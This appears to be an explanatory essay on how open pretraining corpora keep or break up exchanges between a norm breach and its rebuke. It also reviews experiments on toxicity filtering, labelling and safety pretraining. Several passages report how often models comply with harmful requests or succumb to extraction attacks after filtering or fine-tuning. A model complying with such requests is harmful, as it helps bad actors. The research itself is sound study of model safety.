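Keeping only the latest version of each wiki page often separates a rebuke from its cause. Suppose an editor adds gossip to an article, and another removes it and objects on the talk page. The latest versions contain the objection but not the gossip. Even if the second editor had left the gossip in place, it would be in a separate document from the objection. Misconduct on the talk page itself, such as an insult, can stay next to the replies.

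Editors also warn each other on personal talk pages, whose owners may delete the warnings. A corpus that uses only the latest version of each page would lose the deleted warnings too. Kandpal and colleagues did not apply a toxicity filter to the Wikimedia text, so heated comments still on the page were more likely to stay in the corpus than similar comments on a forum.

### Stack Exchange

On Stack Exchange, users often put corrections in comments rather than answers. They ask for missing code, point out that a question belongs on another site, or complain that an answer ignores the question. A corpus that includes only questions and answers therefore keeps many breaches without the comments that responded to them.

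The Common Pile keeps the comments in its question-and-answer data. Each document contains a question, its answers and the comments on each, so a rebuke stays under the post it criticises. The accepted answer comes first and the others follow in order of votes, which can put an answer before an older one that it corrects. Kandpal and colleagues describe no vote minimum or toxicity filter for this source, and 93% of its documents remained after their filtering.

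If a builder kept only answers with at least three votes, the filter would tend to remove the answers most likely to attract criticism, along with the comments under them. The remaining comments would mostly be about answers that people liked.

Stack Exchange users can also edit a post after someone objects to it. The copies that corpus builders use contain the current text, so "please add the error message" may appear under a question that now includes the message. A model would then be trained on the criticism without the omission that prompted it. An apology or "edited, thanks" in the comments may be the only remaining evidence of the breach.

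Stack Exchange data has also become harder to get. In July 2024 the company stopped publishing it on the Internet Archive. Logged-in users can download a copy for each site, but these copies lack many questions that earlier ones contained, and closed sites have no copies. Kandpal and colleagues had to combine copies that users uploaded in December 2024 with the last official release. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 uses curated Stack Exchange questions and answers, but only in midtraining.

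### GitHub threads, IRC and mailing lists

Discussions on GitHub resemble the Linux patch reviews, with a contribution at the top and reactions below. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues collected issues, pull requests and comments from a public log of GitHub activity since 2011 and grouped them into about 177 million threads. About 30 million remained after they checked the licences.

The GitHub log doesn't record edits, so each comment appears as its author first posted it. If a contributor ignores the template for bug reports and fixes the report after a maintainer complains, the corpus contains the original version. Comments that maintainers later deleted should also remain, because the log records events as they happen. This makes GitHub better than Reddit or Stack Exchange for preserving breaches.

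The builders removed comments from bots, which many projects use to issue routine sanctions. A bot might tell a contributor that he hasn't signed the licence agreement or that his commit message has the wrong format. Without the bot's comment, the thread may show only the mistake and the contributor's reply, "sorry, fixed now". The removed comment would often have explained exactly what the contributor did wrong.

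Threads also had to meet a minimum length, pass a check for English and pass a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.1, stricter than Dolma's 0.4. About 77% passed all three, so the toxicity classifier removed at most 23%, and probably far fewer, since many GitHub threads are only a line or two and may have failed on length. "Please ask on the forum. Closing." is polite enough to pass the toxicity classifier but could easily be too short.

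The corpus also includes public chats from Ubuntu's IRC channels, where users of the operating system have asked for help since 2004. Each document contains one channel's messages for one day. Messages stay in order, but conversations may overlap, and an argument that continues past midnight is split between two documents.

Kandpal and colleagues removed bots and system messages from the chats. When an IRC operator kicks someone out of a channel, the notice is a system message, often with a reason attached. The corpus can therefore include an argument without the notice that someone was kicked out over it. Members of help channels also use commands such as "!ask" to make a bot post standard rules. With the bot's message removed, a newcomer may appear to receive only the command.

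An exchange kept in one document can still be split across training sequences. Kandpal and colleagues trained their Comma models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, while the average IRC document has about 5,600. If the cuts fall at random, an exchange of m tokens has a probability of about m/4,096 of being split. For an exchange of 400 tokens this is roughly 10%, so most short exchanges stay intact.

The Common Pile leaves out Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, because its comments have no open licence. This removes rebukes along with friendly comments. An earlier collection, the Open License Corpus, includes the site's comments despite the lack of a licence.

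Mailing lists and Usenet don't appear as separate sources in Dolma, Dolma 3, the Common Pile or Apertus. Their messages can still enter through web archives, which often put each message on its own page, apart from the rest of its thread. But posters usually quote the lines they are answering, so a single message may contain both the breach and the rebuke, unless deduplication removes the quotation.

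### Courts and parliaments

Court decisions are linked exchanges because judges describe what someone did before they say whether it was wrong. The Common Pile contains 6.7 million American decisions. They had to meet a minimum length and pass the same toxicity threshold as the GitHub threads. About 97% of the documents and 99% of the text survived all processing.

These figures come close to a published retention rate for formal sanctions, although some rulings find that nobody broke a rule. They support the earlier expectation that filters remove very little court-ruling text. The 77% for GitHub isn't directly comparable, because GitHub threads also went through a language filter and are often much shorter.

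Parliamentary records also contain sanction text. If a British MP calls another a liar, the Speaker asks the offender to withdraw the word, and the offender usually does. Hansard, the official record, shows the insult, the rebuke and the withdrawal in order. The Common Pile keeps each session whole and applies no toxicity filter to it. Its House of Commons debates go back to 1918.

Apertus gets its parliamentary text from EuroParl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and uses it to learn translation. The collection pairs single sentences with their translations, so it keeps the text of a rebuke but separates it from the remark that prompted it. A model might learn how to say "I must ask you to withdraw that remark" in French, but it couldn't learn from that sentence what members may not say.

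Courts and parliaments mostly deal with norms that statutes, rulebooks and textbooks also describe. A model trained without court decisions could still learn from those sources that theft is illegal, but it would miss details about how judges apply the law and evidence of which rules the authorities enforce. Court decisions are unlikely to cover the norms of small online communities, such as whether members of a radio forum may bump their threads.

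### Novels, etiquette books and advice columns

Fiction covers a wider range of everyday conduct than forum archives do. A novel can describe a rude remark at dinner, the silence that follows, and the embarrassment of the guest who made it. Novels record some of the looks and silences that enforce unstated norms, which forum archives can't.

The reader still has to work out whether the author agrees with a rebuke. A heroine whom everyone scolds for speaking her mind may be breaking a real norm that the author thinks is foolish. Novelists also choose scenes for their drama, so the share of fictional breaches that draw a rebuke is weak evidence of how often people object in practice.

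The Common Pile includes novels from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, without running them through a toxicity filter. It also includes scanned books from before 1929 and from the Library of Congress, which did go through a toxicity filter. Most of this fiction is old because newer books are still in copyright. It can teach a model older manners, such as when a gentleman should remove his hat, but it doesn't cover recent situations like forwarding a private message to a group chat.

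Old etiquette books have the same limitation. Like the forum's pinned post, they also tend to state rules without showing anyone break them, though some describe an offender and what others thought of him. They are most useful for norms that people at the time knew but rarely discussed.

Advice columns are closer to linked exchanges because a reader describes a conflict, such as a quarrel over a wedding invitation, and the columnist decides who was in the wrong. The corpora discussed here don't list advice columns as a separate source, but the columns can enter through old newspapers and crawled websites. Reddit users also describe conflicts for others to judge. Dolma's processing would separate these stories from the verdicts and delete the shorter verdicts.

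A small part of the Common Pile consists of ready-made tasks for language models. According to Kandpal and colleagues, these include *Moral Stories*, a dataset of short narratives in which a character either follows or breaks a stated norm, and tasks based on Jigsaw's labelled comments. No toxicity filter applies to this part, so the corpus can include a toxic comment in a task on recognising toxicity even when a filter removes a similar comment from forum text.

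All these sources favour norms that are serious, long established or interesting enough to write about. Peer discussion covers local and recent norms, such as one forum's rule about titles, and shows how strongly ordinary members feel about them. It also lets a learner see norms that are still in dispute, such as when half the members object to a practice and half defend it. In those cases there may be no rule to put in a guide.

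### Historical text in Common Corpus

Common Corpus is another large source of old books and newspapers in several languages. *Toxicity of the Commons* describes an early version of the corpus as mostly public-domain text from the 18th and 19th centuries. The 2025 paper *Common Corpus*, which covers the expanded collection, mentions Wikipedia data made in partnership with Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service.

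Classifiers trained on web comments do badly on historical text. One such classifier tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors make such mistakes more likely. Word lists have a similar problem. In one of the newspaper collections, a common insult on these lists always meant a female dog or other female animal.

The researchers therefore trained their own classifier, Celadon. It scores a text from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: violence and abuse, and bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. None of these covers plain rudeness, so a bad-tempered letter to the editor about people who spit in trams should pass.

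The combined scores determine what happens to the text:

- A total of 0 to 3 leaves it unchanged, unless a single category scores 3.
- A total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 with zeros elsewhere, leads to a content warning written by a language model.
- A total of 7 or more leads to a rewrite by the language model.

The scores for any two categories can total at most 6, so the pipeline rewrites a text only if it scores in at least three categories. A newspaper report of a public flogging might get the maximum score for violence, but it would keep its original wording and receive a warning. This preserves many descriptions of harsh punishments, which can be evidence of what people once treated as serious offences.

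The model writes each content warning in response to a prompt to explain why the text may be toxic, using cultural, ethical, legal or moral arguments. The result resembles a linked exchange, with an offensive passage and a criticism of it in the same document. But the criticism comes from a recent language model, so it doesn't show whether the newspaper's readers in 1850 objected, and a learner could mistake a modern norm for one of theirs.

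Rewriting is riskier for sanction text. Suppose a character in a novel abuses a foreign shopkeeper in terms that score highly in three categories, and his sister tells him to be ashamed of himself. The prompt asks for a version with no trace of toxicity that otherwise stays close to the original. If the model softens the abuse but keeps the sister's reply, she will seem to overreact.

Such rewrites are probably uncommon, since no more than 3% of texts in the collections the researchers examined had the highest score in any given category. The classifier's weighted accuracy is also only about 70% to 75% across the categories. That accuracy is measured against labels from another language model, and people had labelled only a handful of texts to check that model.

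### What recent open corpora include

The different aims of these collections affect which communities' rebukes they contain. Discussions on Stack Exchange, GitHub and Ubuntu's IRC channels supply about 20% of the tokens used to train the Comma models, which are based on the Common Pile. All three sources are heavily technical, so the training data should contain many examples of programmers correcting each other and far fewer of parents, neighbours or football fans doing so.

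In Dolma 3, web pages make up 76% of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. The rest is mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedia text. Nearly all its peer discussion must therefore come from web pages, where its survival depends on the extraction and quality filters. According to *Olmo 3*, the builders considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough text to matter at that scale. That rule would exclude a small archive such as the Ubuntu chats, even if it recorded people's norms well.

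Apertus includes some discussion through StarCoderData, a code collection that also contains GitHub issues. For English web text, it relies on selections from FineWeb and DCLM that favour educational or well-structured pages. Wettig and colleagues' audit found that comment pages did badly under the FineWeb-Edu classifier, though Apertus starts with a more lenient version of that selection.

Apertus's toxicity filter covers nine languages and removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, regardless of how abusive that language's documents are overall. The builders exempted code, mathematics and the educational selections, so the filter doesn't apply to much of the English text. Outside the 20 languages with the most web data, they applied neither quality nor toxicity filters. A heated rebuke may therefore be more likely to stay in the corpus if it is in a language with little web data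 than if it is in German or French.

For most of these languages, the builders trained the classifiers on the historical texts behind Celadon and used them on modern web pages. They treated any score above zero as toxic, and violence was by far the most common reason for such a score in Celadon's training data. A classifier trained this way may remove a news report about a battle and keep a forum post in which a regular calls a newcomer an idiot. Nobody has published a test of this, but *Toxicity of the Commons* warns that toxicity classifiers work poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on, though it discusses the reverse case, in which classifiers trained on modern text are used on historical text.

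The Common Pile's builders filtered books from before 1929 with classifiers trained on Jigsaw's internet comments. The classifiers may have removed passages, including scenes in which characters rebuke each other, because of old-fashioned vocabulary or scanning errors.

These corpora are all open, unlike most commercial ones. *Dolma* noted in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, and that even models with public weights were often released without their data. Reddit's agreements with Google and OpenAI suggest that some companies can obtain whole threads that open projects can't. Those companies' corpora might preserve more linked exchanges than Dolma does, or their filters might remove them.

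The table shows how each documented source treats sanction text, before counting losses to general filters such as deduplication.

| Source | Breach | Response | Linked exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit in Dolma | kept if long enough and not removed by moderators | kept only in long comments with at least three votes | no, except in comments that quote the breach |
| Reddit in OLMo 2 and Dolma 3 pretraining | no separate source | no separate source | only in crawled pages |
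| Wikipedia articles in Dolma | described | described | yes, as reported events |
| Wikimedia talk pages in the Common Pile | kept for talk-page conduct, often lost for article edits | kept unless deleted or too short | only for talk-page conduct |
| Stack Exchange in the Common Pile | kept, but possibly corrected since | kept, including comments | yes |
| GitHub threads in the Common Pile | kept as first posted | kept, except from bots | yes, if the thread passes the filters |
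| Ubuntu IRC in the Common Pile | kept | kept, except bot messages and removal notices | yes, mixed with other conversations |
| Hacker News | excluded from the Common Pile | excluded from the Common Pile | no |
| Mailing lists and Usenet | no separate source | no separate source | only in crawled threads or messages with quotations |
| Court decisions in the Common Pile | described by the court | kept | yes |
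| Hansard in the Common Pile | kept | kept | yes |
| EuroParl in Apertus | single sentences | single sentences | no |
| Novels in the Common Pile | narrated | narrated | yes |
| Historical text in Common Corpus | kept, but rewritten if very toxic | kept, but possibly rewritten with the breach | usually |

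## Pretraining experiments: what models lose when toxic text is filtered

An inventory of the rebukes missing from a corpus cannot show whether a model trained on it would behave differently. To test that, researchers train several models on differently filtered versions of the same text and compare them. No published experiment seems to have removed only rebukes. Most experiments remove whole documents that score highly for toxicity, which takes out abuse and pornography along with heated criticism, so their results are only indirect evidence about sanction text.

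### Filtering C4 and the Pile by toxicity

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* describes the first large test, in which researchers trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on variants of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include web pages, books and court records. For the toxicity experiments, they used C4 without its usual word-list filter, scored each document's toxicity with Perspective, and removed documents above a threshold that ranged from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They also tested an inverse filter that removed the least toxic 8% of C4.

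To test toxic generation, the researchers then had each model continue a set of prompts and counted the continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher. To test toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and had it classify new texts. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The table shows the average change relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

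| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

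The strictest filter halved toxic generation but reduced the ability to identify toxicity by about 5%. Identification AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest test set, from a collection of hate speech called DynaHate, but by less than a point on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. On the Pile, the same threshold reduced toxic generation by 31.1% and toxicity identification by 2.7%.

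Perspective both filtered the training data and judged the output, so the fall in toxic generation partly reflects Perspective's own criteria for toxicity. The small differences in identification also need caution, because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The inverse filter still shows a gain of about 1.5% against the second set.

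The loss seems to depend on which documents are removed, though some of it might come from having less text to train on. A quality filter in the same study removed 54% of C4, more than the strictest toxicity filter, yet identification rose by 1.8%. (One caption describes this as a decrease, but the numbers beside it show a rise.) Toxic generation also rose under the quality filter, by 9.6%. More toxic documents tended to have higher quality scores, which fits the audit in which quality classifiers kept a larger share of flagged sentences than of the others.

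At a threshold of 0.3, the filter removed 39% of C4, so it must have removed a lot of text that wasn't abusive, probably including many ordinary scoldings. It may have missed scoldings that came later in long documents, because Perspective scores only the start of a long document.

Another experiment in the study came closer to removing conversation. The researchers trained a model on the Pile without its "social" sources, which include Ubuntu's chat logs, Hacker News, emails and film subtitles. Toxicity identification changed by 0.1% and toxic generation by 0.4%. These sources make up only about 1% of the Pile, so removing them may have been too small a change to have a measurable effect. They may also teach a model things that toxicity tests don't measure.

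### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on clean text from C4 mixed with toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25%, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They ran the training twice for each mixture.

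The researchers suspected that a model which rarely sees toxic text can't represent toxicity cleanly. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i.

A value of 1 means that two concepts lie on the same line, so pushing the model away from one disturbs the other. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

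To look for the same effect in OLMo, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether its input is toxic. Each probe used one attention head, a small component of the network. With 25% 4chan data, average accuracy rose by only about 0.9 percentage points, but more heads had unusually high accuracy. Those heads matter for steering, which shifts the activity of selected heads while the model writes. The researchers steered the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

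The next table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan. The figures are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
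| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a slight gain, while DPO and steering produced large ones. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. With medium-strength steering, however, the 4chan model predicted text about as well as the strongly steered clean model and still scored only 8.2 for toxicity.

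Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with toxic text. With so few prompts, the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiment, and 4chan is a poor stand-in for the rebukes that filters remove. Its users presumably enforce customs, but the experiment did not separate posts that do so from abuse. The result supports the more general idea that later training works better on a concept the model already represents well. A model that has read many rebukes might therefore represent disapproval more clearly, though no one has tested this.

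Filtering works well for some purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats and produced models that resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge. The paper speculates that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, much better than general tendencies such as toxicity. A norm could be either kind. The rule against bumping on one radio forum is a precise fact that few documents record, so a filter could easily erase it. A general readiness to follow local rules is a tendency, and is probably harder to filter out.

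Developers can shape a model's conduct on a subject it doesn't know well, at least in medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of pretraining data token by token. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn about medicine. Rathi and Radford could still align the filtered models on medical topics afterwards.

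### Labelling text instead of deleting it

A corpus builder who wants a politer model can keep the toxic text and mark it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with Detoxify and put a special marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. When started with the "good" marker, the trained model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

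The researchers also tried filtering, which reduced toxicity almost as well. Their filter used the average score of a document's sentences, so it is less likely than a word list to remove a long thread over one toxic sentence. In a thread of 50 sentences where one scores 0.9 and the rest 0.01, the average is below 0.03. On the toxicity task, models trained with markers did at least as well as ordinary models on standard benchmarks, while filtering reduced accuracy somewhat.

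Sentence labels leave every sentence of an exchange in place, so a model could still learn that a scolding tends to follow a bump. But "Bump. Does anybody know why my set hums?" would get the "good" marker and "Stop bumping this shit every two hours" would get the "bad" one, which would teach the model that the scolding is wrong rather than the bump. A model told to write only good text could then bump threads and never object when others did.

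A builder could avoid this by using the rebukes to label posts, marking a post as bad when several members object to it and the poster apologises. The classifier would need whole threads as input, and it would sometimes misclassify a pile-on as a fair correction.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) compared two other kinds of label, the text's toxicity score and a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The sentence worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61% and raising scores on four bias detection tasks by 1.3%. By contrast, toxicity filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* made models worse at a similar kind of task. When Li and colleagues tried the same labels on their small model, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

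If a label covers a whole thread, the exchange stays in the corpus with a warning that applies to both the breach and the rebuke. The label doesn't show which of the two was the offence.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which tokens in the training data make a model toxic and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with untreated models. The method doesn't depend on deleting documents, so the thread around a rude rebuke can stay, but the model would learn least from the rebuke itself.

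### Rewriting harmful pages

For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mix of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They gave web pages a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5, then tested what happened when they removed the unsafe pages or replaced them with rewritten versions. After pretraining, they gave all the models safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Finally, they counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

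The success rate was 38.8% for the model trained on all the pages and 43.8% for the one trained only on pages that scored 0. Removing every unsafe page made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen how people talk about harmful things. But filtering also changed the amount and topics of the training text, which could also explain the result.

Adding rewritten versions of the mildly unsafe pages to the training data reduced the rate to 33.6%. Invented dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and educational articles about why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%. The rate fell to 8.4% with special markers for unsafe text and a method of generating text that avoided those markers.

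One of their examples starts from a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with an empty comment section below the caption. The rewritten page is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind the killings. The original page contained no criticism. The disapproval in the rewrite comes from a recent language model, as with the content warnings in Common Corpus. The original page also mentions that such postcards were popular, which is evidence of what many people at the time tolerated.

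A real exchange would be hard to rewrite under Maini and colleagues' instructions, because they wanted each sentence to be safe when read alone, and a rebuke depends on the text it answers. The model might turn the angry regular's comment into "Frequent bumping is inconsiderate to other members". That would state the norm more clearly than the original, and a learner might find it easier to use, but it would no longer show that a particular member was angry or that forty others had complained in their own words.

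Each refusal dialogue is a linked exchange, since it contains both an improper request and an objection to it. The instructions require the objector to be respectful and avoid personal judgment. The requests cover harms such as fraud, harassment and malware, so a model could learn from them that people shouldn't ask for help with a scam, but it couldn't learn forum etiquette such as not bumping threads.

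A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varies when in training the rewrites, refusals and markers first appear. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) tests rewriting on a collection of hateful statements and fine-tunes existing models on the results. Neither experiment is designed to compare intact exchanges with broken ones.

### Recognising toxicity and inferring a norm

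A model can be excellent at recognising toxicity without having learned any of a forum's norms. Given the bumping thread, it would correctly flag "Learn to read, idiot" but not the bump. Asked who had behaved badly, it might name the regular and miss the newcomer. The 5% loss in toxicity identification therefore can't be used to estimate how much worse a model would become at telling a norm from a mere regularity.

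Tests of that distinction would have to ask separately about what people do and what they approve of. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) comes close. It reports that when a model picks an answer from many possible ones, the answer shifts from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. In an invented example, newcomers to the radio forum wait an average of 5 hours before bumping, while members think they should wait 24. A model that answered "about 12 hours" when asked how long newcomers wait would be mixing the actual wait with the approved one.

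The shift also appeared for new concepts that the researchers described in the prompt, and the models' ideals did not always match those of human participants. This suggests that models hold some information about what people value as well as what they do. The result doesn't show whether that information came from rebukes, stated rules or training after pretraining. Ideals also differ from norms. Many people think daily exercise is ideal, but few would rebuke a neighbour for skipping a run.

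None of the pretraining experiments described above included a test like this. A suitable one could use three versions of the same collection of forum threads: one complete, one without the rebukes, and one without an equal number of other replies of similar length. A researcher could train the same small model on each version, then ask how common each behaviour is and whether members would object to it. If removing rebukes made the answers less accurate than removing other replies did, but only on the question about objections, that would be direct evidence that rebukes carry information the rest of the text lacks.

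### Whether post-training can supply the norms

A developer might reply that these losses don't matter much because language models learn norms later, in post-training, when people or other models show them good answers, rank their attempts, and sometimes give them written principles. A model doesn't have to infer from old forum arguments that harassment is wrong if its developer tells it so.

This is a good reply for norms that a developer has thought of, but it is less convincing as a claim that post-training makes the pretraining corpus irrelevant. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the models were all fine-tuned on labelled toxic text before the identification tests, and the effect of the filters persisted. Korbak and colleagues found that adding their markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training always left models more toxic than using them from the start. Even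 a tenth is much more than the 0.1% to 1.6% of the training budget used in the fine-tuning work they cite. But they left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use far more, because their attempts at it were not competitive.

The models in *Safety Pretraining* also looked alike at first. Safety training brought harmful answers close to zero for all of them, but fine-tuning on mathematics then nearly quadrupled the rate for the standard model and barely changed it for the safety-pretrained one. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a similar effect from a much smaller change. Two models finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then received the same later training. On one set of unsafe requests, a measure of how far refusals had eroded was 51.2 with web text and 35.7 with safety text. A single pass through the 219 million distinct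 tokens of safety text gave 35.3, so repetition doesn't explain the gain.

These experiments make it plausible that gaps in pretraining would weaken a model's later grasp of norms, but they concern refusals and toxicity in small models and don't measure that effect. The success with medical topics is some evidence against it.

A more basic limit of post-training is that somebody has to write the norms down or at least recognise them. Lists of harmful requests include fraud and malware because developers worry about them, but they are unlikely to include the customs of radio restorers or rules such as how close to stand to a stranger. Users can fill some of these gaps by pasting a forum's rules into the prompt, but that doesn't help with unwritten norms.

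### Why developers filter, and why some hold back

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* observes that even developers who publish their filtering procedures rarely document why they chose them. In its experiments, the two usual benefits of filtering, less toxic output and better benchmark scores, came from different filters. Quality filters raised average scores on question-answering tests by 0.7% to 2.5% but made models more toxic. Toxicity filters made models less toxic, but all except the most lenient lowered the question-answering average, by up to 2.7%. An inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic text, raised that average by 1.7%.

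The safety benefit is most valuable when a model will run without careful post-training. Anyone can download an open base model and use it as it is, or train away its polite behavior. For such a model, the rise from 41.4 to 49.5 in the 4chan experiment is a real drawback. Steering could have removed the rise, but that is little help to a user who doesn't steer.

Developers who limit filtering worry about what else it removes. Korbak and colleagues argue that deleting all undesirable text severely limits a model's abilities and can worsen existing social biases. The survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) calls strict filtering a double-edged sword and cites research in which biased training data made a model better at detecting bias. According to the survey, Meta's developers chose not to filter unsafe content comprehensively when they pretrained Llama 2, and warned that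 the model might behave harmfully without careful alignment.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* similarly recommends that pretraining preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity and that later methods restrain its output. A developer who followed this advice would keep more of the heated rebukes, but only because they resemble the abuse the model is supposed to recognise.
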